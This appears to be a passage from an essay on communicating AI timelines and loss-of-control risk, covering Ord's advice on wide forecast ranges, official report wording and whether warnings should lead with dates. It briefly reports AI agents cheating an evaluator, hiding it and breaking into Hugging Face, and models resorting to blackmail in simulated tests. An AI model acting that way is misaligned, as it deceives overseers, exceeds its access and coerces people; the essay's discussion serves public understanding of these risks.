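In "Broad Timelines", Ord advises researchers who give a range of dates to make it very wide, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree about when AI will transform the world, and someone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that she sees the matter more clearly than nearly all of them. Second, many of these people are very unsure themselves. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Every 80% range in a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected that year was at least 50 years wide.

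Ord is mainly concerned with planning. The next American presidential term is the most likely one in Kokotajlo's forecast, at 35%, but a government that planned only for that term would be unprepared in the other 65% of cases.

He recommends putting some extra effort into preparing for AI to arrive early, because the world would be least prepared then. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that need five years or more. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members. He guesses that when someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first. Different people can prepare for different arrival dates, as long as someone prepares for each.

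Ord shows how to put a wide spread of dates into words by imagining a policymaker who has finally understood Kokotajlo's forecast. The policymaker says that nobody has any idea when it will happen, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a one in five chance it falls outside even that range. Ord admits that "no idea" understates what the forecast contains, but thinks it is a much better summary than "four years".

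The policymaker's version works because it gives both ends of the range and the chance that the range is wrong, and uses units that politicians plan by. Adding the median would help too. A speaker could present Ord's forecast of transformative AI as about a 10% chance that it comes within three years, a 50% chance that it comes by 2038, and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. She might tell a parent that it could come before his daughter leaves primary school, or that his daughter's grandchildren could still be waiting for it.

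One problem with this advice is that a minister who hears "next year or 24 years from now" may pick whichever date suits his budget, as Ord expects many to do. Expert disagreement is also a weaker reason for a wide range when one expert has better evidence than the rest. Kokotajlo's group brought its forecast forward to 2027 after METR had seen internal data from Anthropic that outsiders could not check. Ord addresses his argument to "most of us", and people with access to such data may reasonably be more confident. A speaker should give the range she believes. If she expects superintelligence next year, giving a range of a century to sound modest would mislead people as badly as a false deadline.

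### How official reports word it

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and they disagree about loss of control, so the wording had to suit people with very different estimates. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions that would all have to be met: AI capable of undermining control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allows it to.

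Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find such scenarios implausible while others find them likely enough to deserve attention, and that policymakers face a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". They also argue from lead time, saying that managing the risk could require substantial preparation in advance. They give no probability and no year, so a careful reader should not come away with a date. But someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both accept this wording, which gives a minister little help in deciding how much to spend.

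The Safety Report states separately that "Current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks". Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, and his colleagues based that assessment on evidence from before December 2025, when AI agents still failed reliably at longer tasks. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into Hugging Face. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quoted Bengio, its co-chair, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). He said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

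The panel used a broader definition of loss of control than the Safety Report did, covering any situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. People stopped these agents, so the incident was not a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. A reader who missed this difference could easily conclude that Bengio had reversed himself in seven months. A sentence about current models therefore needs a definition and a date, and the speaker has to check it again before she repeats it.

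The panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, also explains that the brief gives no probability or timing for a severe loss of control, and that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will be able to control more capable ones. These caveats help keep readers from taking the brief as a prediction of when control will be lost or as reassurance that it won't be.

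*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for most of the components of loss of control, but still concludes that regulators should go on monitoring them. A reader could take "weak plausibility" to mean either that the event is unlikely or that the evidence for it is thin. Stating the likelihood and the strength of the evidence in separate sentences would have avoided this ambiguity.

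Engineers can also plan for a danger without setting a date for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that timelines are uncertain and that a very capable form of AGI could plausibly arrive before 2030. It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if such a system arrived early.

### Should a warning lead with its date?

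People who agree about the danger disagree about how much to talk about dates. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks anyone who expects powerful AI very soon should say so loudly and in public, so that others can treat the problem with suitable urgency and the forecaster can admit the mistake if nothing happens. Kokotajlo has done this for years, publishing his forecasts and their revisions.

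The best argument for stating dates is that people will infer one even if the forecaster doesn't give it. Yudkowsky has insisted that he doesn't know when AI will become dangerous. A critic replied that Yudkowsky had bet on the world ending by 2030, had suggested that today's small children might not live to see kindergarten, and had argued far more against late forecasts than early ones. From this the critic inferred a median of 2028 to 2030. Whether or not that inference is fair, nobody can score a forecast that Yudkowsky never stated, whereas anyone can check Kokotajlo's.

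The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to developing the most advanced models, thinks dates have become a distraction. In her view, people have known for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close, and a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth much. She has seen people abandon projects that would have been most useful in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which turned out to be worse. Forecasts also let listeners quibble over dates instead of considering the evidence of danger.

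One reply to her was that most people, including many who will make the important decisions, don't yet believe that such AI could arrive within a decade. For them, a careful forecast may be the reason to pay attention. A specific forecast can also help someone who vaguely feels that disaster is inevitable and nothing can be done.

Yudkowsky complained that the title "AI 2027" would lose its authors credibility when 2027 came, and that part of the loss would fall on people who had been more careful. Kokotajlo answered that the group would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected beforehand. Kokotajlo's own favourite in the authors' vote had been "What 2027 Looks Like". In retrospect, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. A colleague pointed out that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks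 like and is mostly about the trends leading up to it. The year therefore described the contents, but it also made the scenario easy to read as a deadline.

A speaker can settle much of this dispute by asking whether her advice would change if the date moved by ten years. The PauseAI leader would want a halt either way, so she loses little by starting with the danger and giving her dates when someone asks. A student choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job in government needs the dates first, and so does an official deciding whether chip controls that work for only a few years are worth having. A forecaster who wants people to judge her record has to publish dates. A scientist speaking for colleagues with different timelines should start with the danger and make clear that any year she mentions is her own estimate.

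No experiment has compared the two approaches on the same audience, so these recommendations rest on judgment. Researchers could adapt the four-message test described earlier by putting the date in the first sentence for half the participants and in the last sentence for the rest.

### Questions for listeners and reporters

When a speaker leaves something out, an interviewer can often get it with one more question. Davila Montenegro, a physicist and science communicator, wrote advice for editors two weeks after Coxon resigned, and most of it works for readers too. Five questions cover the main points:

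1. **Which system?** If the answer is "AI", ask whether the speaker means something on sale now, its next version or a machine that nobody has built.
2. **What event?** A large cyberattack and human extinction are both catastrophes. Evidence that AI could help cause the attack doesn't establish how likely extinction is.
3. **Whose estimate?** Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believed. Davila Montenegro wants editors to disclose relevant institutional interests, but not to treat them as proof of insincerity.
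4. **By when, and how likely by then?** This applies to research on warnings as well. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reported Hoes and Gilardi's experiments under a headline that doesn't mention that people were judging catastrophes over only the next ten years.
5. **What kind of evidence?** It might be a laboratory result, an expert's forecast or an imagined scenario, and Davila Montenegro thinks the opening paragraphs should say which.

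Warnings that cite experiments need particular care, because a real experiment can seem to support a claim it didn't test. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies had resorted to blackmail in simulated offices, in scenarios deliberately designed to leave them few harmless options. This is evidence that models can behave this way, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use, much less how likely extinction is. METR's measurements are also easy to misread. A "50% time horizon" of three hours means that a model succeeds half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take a human expert three hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for three hours on any task.

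A reporter should also ask where a percentage came from. An article that prints Christiano's 15% could add in half a sentence that the figure is a subjective belief.
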